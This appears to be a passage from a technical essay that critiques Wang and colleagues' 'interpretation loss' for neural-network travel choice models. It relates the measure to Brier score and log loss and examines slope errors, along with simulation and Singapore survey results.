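Here s*(x) is the true choice probability function and s(x) is the model's estimate. P is the distribution of circumstances, so errors count for more in common circumstances than in rare ones. With a sample of N people, the integral becomes an average:

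(1/N) Σ (s*(x_i) − s(x_i))²

A model with a loss of zero gives the right probability in essentially all circumstances that occur. In the 2021 journal version, Wang and colleagues give the measure a more neutral name, function approximation loss, but still present it as a metric of interpretation quality.

For example, suppose half the commuters pay a 2-dollar fare and have a 39 per cent probability of taking the bus, while the other half pay 3 dollars and have a 35 per cent probability. A model that predicts 44 and 40 per cent is off by 0.05 each time, for a loss of 0.05², or 0.0025. A model that predicts 37 per cent for everyone is off by 0.02, for a loss of 0.0004. The second model's loss is about a sixth of the first's, even though the first model gets the effect of the extra dollar exactly right and the second implies that the fare has no effect.

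The loss can therefore rank two imperfect models in the wrong order for a planner setting fares, because it averages errors in the level of the probability, while the planner needs to know how the probability changes with the fare.

Because the loss is weighted by P, it gives no weight to what a model predicts at 5 dollars if every commuter in the data paid between 1 and 3 dollars. A model with zero interpretation loss can therefore still be wrong about a 5-dollar fare, or about a service that does not exist yet, and the planner may be considering either one.

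s*(x) also need not be causal. Suppose fares are higher in the city centre, where parking is scarce, and the survey did not record parking. The true probability of taking the bus, given what the survey recorded, may then rise with the fare. A perfect estimate of s*(x) would reproduce this pattern, even though raising fares would not attract passengers. The problem is smaller in surveys like the Singapore one, where Wang and colleagues set the costs and times of hypothetical trips, using a design that keeps costs and times from varying together. However, the respondents only said what they would choose.

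### Calculating the planner's quantities from s(x)

Wang and colleagues chose this measure because most of the economic information that planners want can be derived from s(x). In their paper on extracting such information from networks, Wang and colleagues describe the main uses. For a choice between two options, the calculations are:

| Quantity | Calculation | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | Average of s(x) over all commuters | Assessing the market power of competing services |
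| Elasticity | (ds/dx) × (x/s) | Judging how far a toll or subsidy would change travel |
| Value of time | Slope of s(x) in time ÷ slope in cost | Pricing the time that a new project would save |
| Difference in utility | log[s / (1 − s)] | Estimating changes in welfare |

For example, two values of s(x) are enough to calculate the Bay Area commuter's elasticity of −0.25. Raising the 2-dollar fare by one cent (0.5 per cent) lowers the probability of taking the bus from 39.47 to 39.42 per cent, a relative fall of about 0.125 per cent. Dividing −0.125 by 0.5 gives the elasticity, and the same method works for a neural network.

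Welfare takes another step. Wang and colleagues use the standard formula, which for two options is

change in welfare = (1/α) × [log(e^V_bus + e^V_car) after − log(e^V_bus + e^V_car) before]

where α is the utility of one dollar. If only the bus fare changes, the car's utility stays the same, and the term in square brackets equals the fall in the logarithm of the probability of driving. Raising the fare from 2 to 3 dollars increases that probability from 60.5 to 65.3 per cent, so the term is log(0.605/0.653), or about −0.076. A dollar is worth 0.206 units of utility to this commuter, which makes the loss about 37 cents per round trip. That is plausible for someone who takes the bus a little more than a third of the time.

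Market shares depend on the values of s(x), while elasticities and values of time depend on its slopes, which can be badly wrong even when the estimated values are accurate. Suppose a network's estimate for this commuter ripples around the true curve, never more than one percentage point away, and completes a ripple every 63 cents of fare. Its average squared error is only 0.00005. But the ripple changes the estimated slope by up to 10 percentage points per dollar in either direction, which is twice the size of the true slope, about −5 percentage points per dollar. At a fare of around 2 dollars, the estimated elasticity could be anywhere from about −0.76 to +0.26.

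Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, although mathematicians can prove that an estimated function converges to the true one, proving the same for its slopes is much harder because the estimate may not have a slope everywhere. An accurate s(x) therefore provides complete economic information only if its slopes are also accurate, and the interpretation loss does not directly measure the accuracy of the slopes.

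### Estimating a function instead of coefficients

Econometricians usually interpret a choice model through its coefficients. Wang and colleagues give three reasons for interpreting the whole function s(x) when the model is a neural network:

- A simple network can have tens of thousands of weights, too many to discuss individually.
- Different weights can produce the same function. If two units in a layer swap places and take their connections with them, no prediction changes. A single layer of 100 units has about 10^158 such orderings.
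- Meaningful information may lie in a whole layer rather than in individual units. They take this from a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who studied networks in other fields.

The third reason depends on evidence about particular networks and could fail for others. The second holds however well researchers come to understand individual units, because a weight that could have taken many other values without changing any prediction cannot by itself correspond to a fact about commuters.

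This is also why choice modellers have traditionally avoided such models. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues explain that they want a model to be identifiable, meaning that no two sets of coefficients give the same probabilities. Otherwise the interpretation of the coefficients is ambiguous. Interpreting the function instead of the coefficients removes this objection, because all the equivalent sets of weights share one s(x) and therefore one elasticity.

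However, without identifiable coefficients, modellers cannot calculate the usual standard errors or run many of the usual statistical tests. A logit gives the planner a value of time with a conventional margin of error, but with a network the modeller has to estimate the uncertainty another way, for example by training the network many times on different samples.

A modeller can treat a logit in the same way, because its coefficients compactly describe its choice probability function. Interpretation loss therefore lets modellers compare logits and networks on a common scale, which advocates of simulatability lack.

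### Approximation error and estimation error

A model can be far from the true function for two reasons. The type of model may be unable to represent how people behave, or the modeller may have too little data to find the best version of it. Write F for all the functions that a type of model can represent, s_F for the one closest to the truth, and ŝ for the one that training produces. Then

L(ŝ) = [L(ŝ) − L(s_F)] + L(s_F)

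The term in square brackets is the estimation error, and L(s_F) is the approximation error. (The general formula also subtracts the loss of the true function, but for interpretation loss that term is zero.) Strictly, Wang and colleagues average both errors over the samples the modeller might have drawn.

Suppose commuters hardly mind the first ten minutes of delay but strongly resent every minute after that. A logit with a single coefficient for time treats all minutes alike, so it has an approximation error that more data will not remove. A flexible network can represent the change at ten minutes. But if it is trained on only 200 commuters, it may also pick up accidents of the sample, such as three people who happened to drive on days with a 25-minute delay. This adds to its estimation error.

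A network with enough freedom in its weights cannot have a larger approximation error than the logit, because it can reproduce any logit exactly. Take the earlier formula for the difference in utility between bus and car:

u = 0.2 + 0.3c − 0.04t

A layer that replaces negative numbers with zero can carry the value u in two units, one holding max(0, u) and the other max(0, −u). For the commuter with u = −0.4, they hold 0 and 0.4. Later layers can pass both numbers on unchanged, and the output layer subtracts the second from the first to recover −0.4. If the logit is the true model, both it and the network therefore have an approximation error of zero.

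Networks can also represent far more functions than logit models can. Mathematicians proved around 1990 that a network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Later work showed that, in many settings, deep networks need exponentially fewer units than shallow ones to do so. These results apply only to functions of the network's inputs, so a network cannot represent the effect of weather on people's choices if nobody recorded the weather.

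A network with a smaller approximation error is not necessarily the better model, because flexibility tends to increase estimation error. Wang and colleagues call large estimation error the major challenge of neural networks and say that, in theory, networks need not outperform logits. If interpretability means closeness to the true behavioural mechanism, the case for networks therefore depends on keeping estimation error small.

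### Why the size of the weights matters more than their number

The traditional worry is that a model with more parameters than observations must overfit. In their 2019 paper, Wang and colleagues use statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well models generalise from samples, to argue that the number of parameters is the wrong thing to count. They measure a model's flexibility by its Rademacher complexity:

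R(F) = E max |(1/N) Σ ε_i f(x_i)|

Each ε_i is a coin flip that equals +1 or −1. The maximum is over all functions f that the type of model can represent, and E is the average over the coin flips. The formula measures how well the best-fitting function can match random noise. On average, a single fixed function barely matches the noise. A type of model that can match almost any pattern of coin flips can also match chance patterns in survey data.

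The proof that this quantity limits the estimation error uses an imaginary second sample from the same population. Overfitting makes a model do better on the sample it was trained on than on the other one. But both samples come from the same population, so swapping any observation with its counterpart makes no difference on average, and a coin flip can decide each swap. This leads to a general limit of twice the Rademacher complexity of the model's errors. For interpretation loss, Wang and colleagues get

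estimation error ≤ 4 × R(F)

They then calculate R(F) one layer at a time. For suitably scaled inputs, a linear formula with d inputs has a complexity of at most √(log d / N). Each of the network's D layers multiplies this by at most 2M_j, where M_j is the largest total, ignoring signs, of the weights leading into any unit in layer j. The result is

R(F) ≤ √(log d) × (2M_1 × 2M_2 × … × 2M_D) / √N

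The number of weights does not appear in this formula. If we replace one unit with two identical copies and halve the weights that lead out of each, the network has more weights but computes the same function, and every M_j stays the same. A limit based on the number of weights would get worse.

Wang and colleagues calculate a VC dimension of about 3 million for their network, which has five layers of 100 units each. The VC dimension, an older measure of flexibility, is the largest number of cases that a type of model can sort into two groups in every possible way, and it grows with the number of weights. With a million observations, the corresponding upper bound on the Rademacher complexity is about 26. This bound is useless for errors scored as 0 or 1, because the complexity then cannot exceed 1.

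The limit based on the size of the weights can be informative only if the weights are small. With 20 inputs, five layers and a million observations, it puts the estimation error below 0.22 when the weights into each unit add up to at most 1. If they add up to 2, the limit rises to about 7, which is uninformative because interpretation loss can never exceed 1. With 10,000 observations, even the smaller weights give a limit of 2.2. The random starting weights that Wang and colleagues used typically add up to more than 10 for a unit with 100 inputs.

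Modellers can shrink the weights by penalising their size during training, whereas the number of weights is fixed once they have chosen the network's shape. But a strong penalty may exclude the function closest to the truth, which would increase the approximation error. A tighter version of the limit avoids doubling with every layer, though it still multiplies the sizes of the weights together.

The proof also assumes that training finds the network that fits the sample best. As Wang and colleagues note elsewhere, training often stops at a solution that is better only than nearby ones. The theory therefore shows that a network with far more weights than observations can avoid overfitting, but not that any particular network has. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even their better limit is loose compared with the errors in their simulations.

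## Whether the second definition differs from predictive accuracy

In the 2021 journal version of their paper, Wang and colleagues call their measure of interpretation categorically different from measures of prediction, even though coming close to the true choice probabilities sounds much like predicting well. Anyone with survey data can calculate a prediction measure from the model's output and the choices people made, but the interpretation loss also requires s*(x), which is unknown outside simulations.

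This difference affects what a researcher can calculate, but the measures may still agree about which model is better. They always agree when prediction is scored with one common measure.

### The Brier score

Suppose that 30 of every 100 commuters in the same recorded circumstances take the bus, so s* = 0.3, and that a model predicts s = 0.4. Let Y be 1 for a commuter who takes the bus and 0 for one who drives. The Brier score is the average of (Y − s)², the squared gap between what the model predicted and what the person did. The gap is 0.6 for the bus passengers and 0.4 for the drivers, so the score is

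0.3 × 0.6² + 0.7 × 0.4² = 0.22

A model that predicted exactly 0.3 would still score 0.21, because people who look the same in the data make different choices. The remaining 0.01 is (0.3 − 0.4)², the interpretation loss.

The same split works for any model. Write the error as

Y − s = (Y − s*) + (s* − s)

and square it. The result is the square of each part plus twice their product. Among commuters with the same x, the second part is a fixed number and the first averages zero, so the product averages zero too. The average of (Y − s*)² is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, which is s*(1 − s*). Averaging over all commuters gives

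E[(Y − s)²] = E[(s* − s)²] + E[s*(1 − s*)]

*Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (Nakatani and Hashimoto, 2026) derives this identity for medical predictions and calls the last term irreducible uncertainty. This term does not depend on the model, so if two models make predictions for the same commuters, subtracting one Brier score from the other cancels it and leaves the difference in interpretation loss.

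Take the earlier example in which half the commuters have a 39 per cent probability of taking the bus and the other half, who pay a dollar more, have a 35 per cent probability:

| | Predicts 44% and 40% | Predicts 37% for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation loss | 0.0025 | 0.0004 |
| Irreducible uncertainty | 0.2327 | 0.2327 |
| Brier score | 0.2352 | 0.2331 |

A planner with real data sees only noisy estimates of the last row, but the gap in that row is 0.0021, the same as in the first row. With enough held-out data, the planner can therefore rank models by their closeness to s*. Here the gap would be twice its standard error with about 2,500 held-out commuters. Wang and colleagues' Singapore study had 1,684 observations in its test set, so a gap of this size could easily go unnoticed there.

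Nakatani and Hashimoto also show how to find out why one model scores worse, again without knowing s*. They split the difference between two Brier scores into three parts:

[(mean of s₁ − mean of Y)² − (mean of s₂ − mean of Y)²] + [Var(s₁) − Var(s₂)] − 2 Cov(Y, s₁ − s₂)

In the example, this comes to 0.0025 + 0.0004 − 0.0008 = 0.0021. The first model overestimates total ridership by five percentage points, which adds 0.0025. The other two parts together subtract 0.0004, because the model's predictions fall as the fare rises, as the true probabilities do. A planner could make the model perfect by subtracting five points from every prediction. When Nakatani and Hashimoto applied the method to hospital readmissions, they found models with similar Brier scores whose second and third parts were much larger and cancelled each other out.

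### What the score leaves unknown

Held-out data do not reveal the interpretation loss itself. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example that can be adapted to commuters. Half of a town's commuters have a 90 per cent probability of taking the bus, the other half have a 10 per cent probability, and the recorded variables identify which half each commuter belongs to. A model that predicts 50 per cent for everyone has a Brier score of 0.25, of which 0.16 is interpretation loss. In a second town, where everyone has a 50 per cent probability, the same model also scores 0.25, but its interpretation loss is zero.

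The planner also can't treat a score of zero as the target. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) proves that even the true probabilities score above zero if at least one outcome is uncertain. If many commuters shared exactly the same circumstances, the planner could estimate their true probability of taking the bus by counting how many took it, but with 25 recorded variables, as in Singapore, few people match on all of them.

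A better model does give a lower limit on the first model's interpretation loss. If the better model scores 0.12 in the first town, irreducible uncertainty cannot exceed 0.12, so the first model's interpretation loss must be at least 0.13. Only a simulation gives the exact loss and shows whether the best available model is close enough to be useful.

The first town also shows that a calibrated model can still have interpretation loss. Calibration means, for example, that half of the people to whom a model gives a 50 per cent probability make that choice. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado divide the distance from s* into miscalibration and the information lost when a model gives the same probability to people whose true probabilities differ. The constant model is perfectly calibrated, so its whole loss of 0.16 is lost information.

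### Log loss

Choice modellers usually fit and compare models by likelihood, which amounts to using the log loss. For each person, this is −log of the probability that the model gave to the option they chose. With s* = 0.3 and s = 0.4, the average is

−0.3 log 0.4 − 0.7 log 0.6 = 0.6325

The true probabilities would average 0.6109, a quantity called the entropy. The difference, 0.0216, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the model:

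KL = s* log(s*/s) + (1 − s*) log[(1 − s*)/(1 − s)]

The entropy is the same for every model, so held-out log loss ranks models by this divergence. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove the corresponding split for every proper loss, meaning any loss that a forecaster minimises in expectation by reporting the true probabilities. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) had already generalised the decomposition of the Brier score in a similar way.

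The divergence and the squared distance can rank imperfect models differently. Suppose 1 per cent of commuters walk, and one model predicts 3 per cent while another predicts 0.01 per cent. The second has the smaller squared difference, 0.0001 against 0.0004, but its divergence is about four times as large, because log loss heavily penalises a near-zero prediction for something that does happen. A modeller who ranks by log loss will therefore sometimes choose a model with a higher interpretation loss. The disagreement disappears as models approach the truth, since with two options the divergence is at least twice the squared difference.

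### Hit rate

The contrast between prediction and interpretation made more sense in the 2019 version of the paper, where Wang and colleagues defined prediction loss as the share of people whose choice the model gets wrong when it has to name a single option. A model can have a high hit rate (one minus this share) without being close to s*.

Suppose every commuter has a 51 per cent probability of taking the bus. A model that puts this probability at 49 per cent predicts that everyone will drive, and is right for 49 per cent of people. A model that puts it at 99 per cent predicts that everyone will take the bus, and is right for 51 per cent. The second model has the highest possible accuracy, but its interpretation loss is 0.2304, against 0.0004 for the first. A planner who added up the second model's probabilities would order enough buses for 99 per cent of commuters, when only about 51 per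 cent would use them.

A model with a very low interpretation loss must also predict almost as accurately as possible. A standard result in classification theory is that a model's hit rate falls short of the best possible by at most twice the square root of its interpretation loss. If the loss is 0.0001, the shortfall is at most two percentage points.

Hit rates can also hide differences between models in real surveys. *Deep neural networks for choice analysis* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared a network with a logit on 2,000 held-out London trips. The network predicted the right option for 72.9 per cent of trips and the logit for 73.0 per cent, but the network's average log loss was 0.646, against 0.683 for the logit. By the identity above, the network's average divergence from the true probabilities was an estimated 0.037 lower than the logit's.

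The 2021 version added log loss to its measures of prediction, which removed most of the contrast between the second definition and predictive accuracy. The interpretation loss still differs from hit rate, but it differs from the Brier score only by a constant.

### Accurate probabilities with wrong slopes

The rippling estimate in the earlier example had a very small interpretation loss but badly wrong slopes, and narrower ripples make the slopes worse without raising the loss. If the estimate is the true function plus 0.01 sin(100x), where x is the fare in dollars, the ripples are ten times narrower than the earlier ones, but the average squared error is still 0.01²/2, or 0.00005. The slope of the added term is cos(100x), which ranges from −1 to 1. For the Bay Area commuter with a 2-dollar fare, whose true elasticity is about −0.25, the estimated elasticity could therefore be anywhere from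 −5.3 to +4.8.

Adding a ripple of 0.01 sin(kx) to the true function produces an interpretation loss of 0.00005 for any large k, while the ripple's slope reaches 0.01k. So no positive interpretation loss, however small, guarantees an accurate elasticity by itself. Held-out data would hardly help, because the difference in Brier score between the true function and the rippled one would reach twice its standard error only with about 76,000 commuters.

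Real networks show a milder form of this. Wang and colleagues trained the same network 100 times on the same data from Singapore. Its predicted market share for driving averaged 46.9 per cent, close to the actual 44.5, with a standard deviation of only 1.8 points across trainings. But the elasticity of driving with respect to its cost averaged −1.9, with a standard deviation of 5.0.

A model's slope can be wrong without noticeably raising the loss only if the error soon reverses. If the slope is wrong by 5 percentage points per dollar over a one-dollar range of fares, the error in the level must change by 5 points over that range, and the loss will reflect this. Economists have used this fact to estimate elasticities. *An Elasticity can be Estimated Consistently without a Priori Knowledge* (Elbadawi, Gallant and Souza, 1983) shows that estimates can converge to the true elasticities even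 when nobody knows the form of the consumer's utility function, if one assumes that elasticities of substitution "cannot oscillate wildly" over the region of interest. Gallant's *The Fourier flexible form* proposes building the unknown function from sines and cosines, because such a series can approximate both the function and its first derivatives.

The corresponding change to the interpretation loss is to add the error in the slope:

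∫ [(s* − s)² + λ(ds*/dx − ds/dx)²] dP(x)

This distance is a squared Sobolev norm. The number λ sets how much slopes matter compared with levels. With λ = 1, the rippled function's loss rises from 0.00005 to about 0.5. The slope part is harder to estimate from a survey, because a person's choice is a noisy reading of s*(x) at the fare they faced, but nobody observes a slope as directly.

Feng and colleagues offer a measure that a modeller can calculate without s*. They raise an option's cost slightly for each person and count how often the model's predicted probability falls:

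(1/N) Σ 1{Δs(x_i)/Δcost < ε}

The term in braces equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Setting ε to zero, or in practice just below zero, gives what is called strong regularity. A small positive ε gives weak regularity, which also accepts people who don't respond.

In one test, a neural network and a logit model were trained on the cheapest four-fifths of 10,000 London trips and tested on the costliest fifth. The network had the better log-likelihood, −1,138 against −1,302, so its probabilities were apparently closer to the truth. But its strong regularity with respect to the public transport fare was 18.5 per cent, against 98.0 per cent for the logit. For about four trips in five, the network predicted that a higher fare would attract passengers. A planner who chose the network for its log-likelihood would have drawn the wrong conclusion about raising fares.

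This measure depends only on the direction of the response. A model that exaggerated every elasticity tenfold would still score 100 per cent, so the measure works better as a warning than as a replacement for the slope term.

### Rare circumstances

The interpretation loss is an average over the people in the data, so a model can be badly wrong about a few of them and still have a low loss. Suppose one model is off by 2 percentage points for everybody, which gives a loss of 0.0004. A second model is exactly right for 99 per cent of commuters and off by 15 points for the 1 per cent who pay 5 dollars. Its loss is 0.01 × 0.15², or about 0.0002, so it ranks above the first model. If the city then charges everyone 5 dollars and the errors at each fare stay the same, the second model's loss rises to 0.0225, more than fifty times the first model's.

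Brier scores have the same weakness. Nakatani and Hashimoto warn that the same two models may compare differently in populations with different characteristics. A planner who cares about high fares can give the 5-dollar commuters more weight in the held-out average, but a test set the size of Singapore's would contain only about 17 of them.

In one of the Singapore networks, the predicted probability of driving wrongly rose as the cost of driving passed 25 dollars, where the survey had few observations. The network still predicted the right option in 58.6 per cent of held-out cases, close to the 60.2 and 59.5 per cent of two other training runs with very different curves.

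### The choice of recorded variables

The true function s*(x) also depends on what x contains. Suppose half of a group of commuters own cars and take the bus with a probability of 10 per cent, while the other half own none and take it with a probability of 70 per cent. If the survey does not include car ownership, s* is 40 per cent for everyone, and a model that predicts 40 per cent has an interpretation loss of zero. Adding car ownership to the survey changes s* to 10 per cent for owners and 70 per cent for non-owners, so the same model has a loss of 0.09 even though the commuters behave as before.

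The Brier score is 0.24 in both cases. All of it counts as irreducible uncertainty without the question, but only 0.15 does with the question. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado make the general point that what counts as "irreducible" depends on what one observes. They add a level for circumstances that nobody recorded, which splits the uncertainty again into a part that better data could remove and a part that would remain.

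According to choice theory, a choice that looks random to the modeller may be definite for the person who makes it. If so, s* would always be 0 or 1 given complete records. There would then be no irreducible uncertainty, and the interpretation loss would equal the Brier score.

Under this loss, "the true behavioural mechanism" means the best possible prediction from a particular questionnaire. Interpretation losses therefore cannot be compared directly between studies that use different questionnaires, although Brier scores still can if the models make predictions for the same people.

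### Accuracy under another name

A sceptic can object that the second definition merely renames accuracy. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) notes that the statistician David Hand, in a 1997 book, had already called this definition's measure, the squared distance from the true probability, "imprecision" and the irreducible part "inseparability". Lipton thought that people ask for interpretability when a test score leaves out something they care about. The second definition's measure ranks models exactly as the expected Brier score does, so it cannot supply what that score leaves out, and it also neglects slopes and rare circumstances.

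Wang and colleagues partly concede this in their paper on extracting economic information, which describes interpreting a network as a prediction-driven process. They quote the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Jann Spiess: "when predictive quality is (consistently) high, some structure must have been found". On this view, accuracy is the reason to trust the information extracted from a model.

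The best reply in defence of the second definition is that "interpretation" means deriving quantities from a model. Choice modellers have always interpreted their models by deriving elasticities, values of time and welfare changes, and a network's choice probability function, s(x), lets them do the same. A program that outputs only the most likely option could have an excellent hit rate but would give a planner none of these quantities.

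The reply justifies calling the activity interpretation, but not measuring its quality this way. If interpretability means that a planner can read correct economic quantities from a model, the natural test is to compare those quantities with the true ones. In a simulation, the researcher knows the true slopes as well as s*, and so can calculate the error in each elasticity and value of time. The rippled function would fail that test, even though its interpretation loss is 0.00005.

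## How well plain neural networks recover choice behaviour

In their 2019 paper, Wang and colleagues measured interpretation loss by simulating choices between two options and fitting a logit model and a neural network to them. They compared the models' hit rates and interpretation losses and plotted how the choice probability changed with one input, but did not calculate errors in elasticities or values of time.

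The network was the five-layer one described earlier, with 20 or 50 inputs and about 2,000 times as many parameters as the logit. Samples ranged from 100 to 1 million observations. The logit's utility was a weighted sum of the inputs, without squares or products.

### Simulations with a known truth

In the simplest simulation, the logit was the true model, with each coefficient set to +1 or −1 at random. The two models therefore differed only in estimation error. The logit came slightly closer to the truth than the network did. With about 10,000 observations, the network's losses were close to the lowest possible, and its curve had the right S shape even though nothing in its design required utility to be linear.

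Real surveys may need more than 10,000 observations, because real choices are harder to predict than simulated ones, and a flexible model more easily fits random patterns in the sample when choices are noisy. Wang and colleagues drew their simulated inputs from a multivariate Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution but did not report its spread or correlations. If the 20 inputs were independent with a standard deviation of 1, the true model would predict the choice correctly about 88 per cent of the time. In the Singapore travel survey, good networks were right about 60 per cent of the time, though with five options instead of two.

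In another simulation, utility also depended on the square of every input, so the effect of an input could reverse. For example, people might drive more as trips get longer, up to the distance at which they start to fly. A logit with one coefficient for distance can only represent driving as steadily more likely or steadily less likely as distance increases. The logit's estimates converged to a wrong curve at about 1,000 observations, and more data did not help. The network needed between 100,000 and 1 million observations to recover the true curve, but its losses were lower than the logit's even in fairly small samples.

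This comparison puts the logit at a disadvantage, since a choice modeller could add squared terms. The true model would then be a logit with 40 coefficients for 20 inputs, and the fitted logit should regain its slight lead. Wang and colleagues point out that a modeller could give the squares to the network as well. The size of the network's advantage still depends on the modeller's skill, because the advantage comes from whatever the modeller left out.

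The most realistic simulation added the product of every pair of inputs to the true utility. Wang and colleagues hid some inputs from both the network and the logit: 5 of the 20, or 20 of the 50. With 50 inputs, the true utility has 1,326 terms, and 830 of them involve at least one hidden input. Neither model matched the truth at any sample size, though the network beat the logit on hit rate and interpretation loss. With 10,000 to 100,000 observations, the network's curves for the recorded inputs came close to the true bell shape.

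Whether a network can do this in a real survey depends on how the hidden inputs are related to the recorded ones. In the earlier parking example, suppose the utility of the bus relative to the car is −f + p, where f is the fare and p is the scarcity of parking, both measured in standard deviations from the average. For an average commuter, the true probability of taking the bus has a slope of −0.25 with respect to the fare. If the survey leaves out parking, and parking is unrelated to fares, the best possible estimate of the slope is −0.21, slightly too flat. But if fares are higher where parking is scarce, with a correlation of 0.8, the estimate shrinks to −0.05, and a planner would conclude that fares hardly matter. A larger sample would not correct this. Wang and colleagues do not say how their inputs were correlated, so their curves may be accurate only when the hidden inputs are independent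 of the recorded ones.

In the 2021 journal version, Wang and colleagues added mixed logit models, whose coefficients vary from person to person. This is a fairer test, because choice modellers often use mixed logits when they expect tastes to differ. They concluded that the network beats ordinary and mixed logits in both prediction and interpretation when the sample has at least about 10,000 observations, there are many inputs or the true process is complex. It does worse in the opposite conditions.

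### The US National Household Travel Survey

Wang and colleagues also compared the two models on the 2017 National Household Travel Survey, which covers about 780,000 trips across the United States. They could compare only the models' predictions of how people travelled and why, which were based on 20 or 50 inputs. They held back 10 per cent of the data for testing and trained the models on samples of 100 to 500,000 trips.

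The logit predicted better with about 1,000 trips, and the network predicted better above 10,000. The logit had stopped improving at around 1,000 trips, while the network was still improving at 500,000. The logit's better predictions with few trips suggest that a linear utility captures a good deal of how people travel, but it also seems to leave something out, since more data did not improve the logit further.

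Both models predicted that people are more likely to drive on longer trips. The logit's curve was nearly straight, while the network's flattened as distance increased. The flattening is plausible because someone who already drives 20 miles has little reason to change mode at 25. However, the true curve is unknown, so plausibility is the only check on the shape of the network's curve.

### Elasticities and values of time in Singapore

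A network can predict well and still give a planner poor elasticities, so Wang and colleagues examined the elasticities directly in their paper on extracting economic information. Their data came from a July 2017 survey of 2,073 people in Singapore, which produced 8,418 usable answers. Each person chose between walking, public transport, ride-hailing, driving and an autonomous vehicle in up to seven hypothetical situations.

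They tried 100 random combinations of settings, such as the number of layers and the strength of the penalties on large weights. They used the most accurate combination, which had five hidden layers, for the 100 trainings mentioned earlier. On average, the 100 resulting networks were 5 to 8 percentage points more accurate than a logit at predicting choices.

Their predicted market shares were also close to the actual ones:

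| | Actual | Selected settings | Random settings | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 9.5% | 9.0% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Public transport | 23.9% | 23.4% | 12.6% | 23.1% |
| Ride-hailing | 10.8% | 10.2% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Driving | 44.5% | 46.9% | 80.4% | 68.6% |
| Autonomous vehicle | 11.2% | 10.5% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

The logit column looks wrong. As Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026), in *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights*, point out, a logit with a full set of constants reproduces market shares. When a modeller fits it by maximum likelihood, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to option k's constant is

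Σ (y_ik − P_ik)

where y_ik is 1 if person i chose k and 0 otherwise, and P_ik is the predicted probability. The slope is zero at the maximum, so the predicted and actual totals must match in the training data. They should nearly match in a random test set too. A logit that puts driving at 68.6 per cent may therefore have lacked constants or been poorly fitted, or the column may count each person's most likely option instead of adding up probabilities. Whichever it was, the table is not evidence that networks recover market shares better than a properly fitted logit.

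Wang and colleagues report elasticities averaged over the 100 trainings. All 14 that relate an option to its own cost or time are negative, as they should be. For example, a one per cent rise in the public transport fare lowers the probability of using public transport by 4.3 per cent, and a one per cent rise in waiting time lowers it by 2.5 per cent.

They call the signs and sizes reasonable, but the fare elasticity is very large. A logit they fitted to Singapore data in 2020 put the bus fare elasticity at −0.58. If these elasticities stayed constant, a 10 per cent fare rise would reduce an operator's revenue by 27 per cent according to the networks, but increase it by 4 per cent according to the logit.

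The effects on competing options are even less convincing. Making one option slower or more expensive should push people towards the others, yet 16 of the 56 average elasticities of this kind are negative. One implies that a one per cent rise in the cost of ride-hailing makes people 2.4 per cent less likely to walk.

One of the trained networks gave a median value of time of 26.80 dollars an hour in the training set and 27.80 in the test set. Wang and colleagues compare this with earlier findings that people value travel time at 21 to 254 per cent of their wage, or about 6 to 70 dollars an hour at the average American wage. This is a weak test, because the range is so wide and the respondents were in Singapore, not America. The same network also gave a sizeable share of people a negative value of time, as if they would pay to travel for longer. The value of time is the slope in time divided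 by the slope in cost, so it becomes very large when the slope in cost is close to zero, and negative when only one of the slopes has the wrong sign.

### Settings, training runs and irregular curves

Wang and colleagues trace the unreliable results to three problems, one of which is sensitivity to the networks' settings. Across the 100 random combinations of settings, the predicted share of driving had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, compared with under 2 for the selected settings. Some networks produced a flat curve, which implies that the cost of driving has no effect on anybody. Choosing settings by accuracy on held-out data removed many of these failures.

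Results also vary between trainings with the same settings and data, because each training starts from different random weights. The elasticity of walking with respect to walking time averaged −5.3, with a standard deviation of 6.9 across trainings. This variation is a problem for a planner who needs one elasticity, though many machine-learning researchers no longer worry about it, because the different solutions predict about equally well and the one that fits the training data best may be overfitted.

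The last problem is local irregularity, in which part of a curve is implausible. In one network, the probability of driving fell from 96.6 to 7.8 per cent as the cost rose from 7 to 9 dollars. Wang and colleagues connect such sharp drops with a known weakness of image classifiers, in which a tiny change to a picture can make the classifier mislabel it with high confidence.

### What averaging over trainings repairs

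Their main remedy is to average the trained networks. If s̄ is the average of the M estimated functions s_1, …, s_M, its interpretation loss is

L(s̄) = (1/M) Σ L(s_m) − (1/M) Σ ∫ (s_m(x) − s̄(x))² dP(x)

The first term is the average loss of the individual networks, and the second measures how much the networks differ. Unless they are all identical, the averaged function is therefore closer to the truth than the individual networks are on average. If one network's curve drops sharply at 8 dollars and another's at 14, their average has two smaller drops, and with 100 networks the drops blend into a slope. In Singapore, the averaged probability of driving fell fastest between about 5 and 20 dollars. The false rise above 25 dollars was only slight in the average.

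Averaging over people similarly lets errors cancel out, which is why the predicted market shares were so stable. It helps a planner less when predicting how one district would respond to a new fare, because the average covers fewer people.

Neither kind of averaging removes an error that most of the networks share. Even the averaged function predicted that people would use public transport less as the cost of driving rose above 20 dollars. The odd link between the cost of ride-hailing and walking also seems too strong to come only from chance differences between trainings. That elasticity averaged −2.4 over 100 trainings, with a standard deviation of 7.6, so the standard error is 0.76 and the average is about three standard errors from zero. All 100 networks learned from the same 5,050 answers, so chance patterns in those answers could affect every network. The spread between trainings therefore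 understates the uncertainty.

The estimated elasticity also depends on whether one averages the networks' elasticities or their probability functions. Suppose that, at a fare of 10 dollars, one network gives a commuter a 50 per cent probability of taking the bus and another gives 2 per cent, and that both have a slope of −2 percentage points per dollar. Their elasticities are −0.4 and −10, which average −5.2. Averaging the probability functions first gives a probability of 26 per cent and an elasticity of −0.77. Wang and colleagues averaged the elasticities, so a few networks with probabilities near zero could explain why their results were so large.

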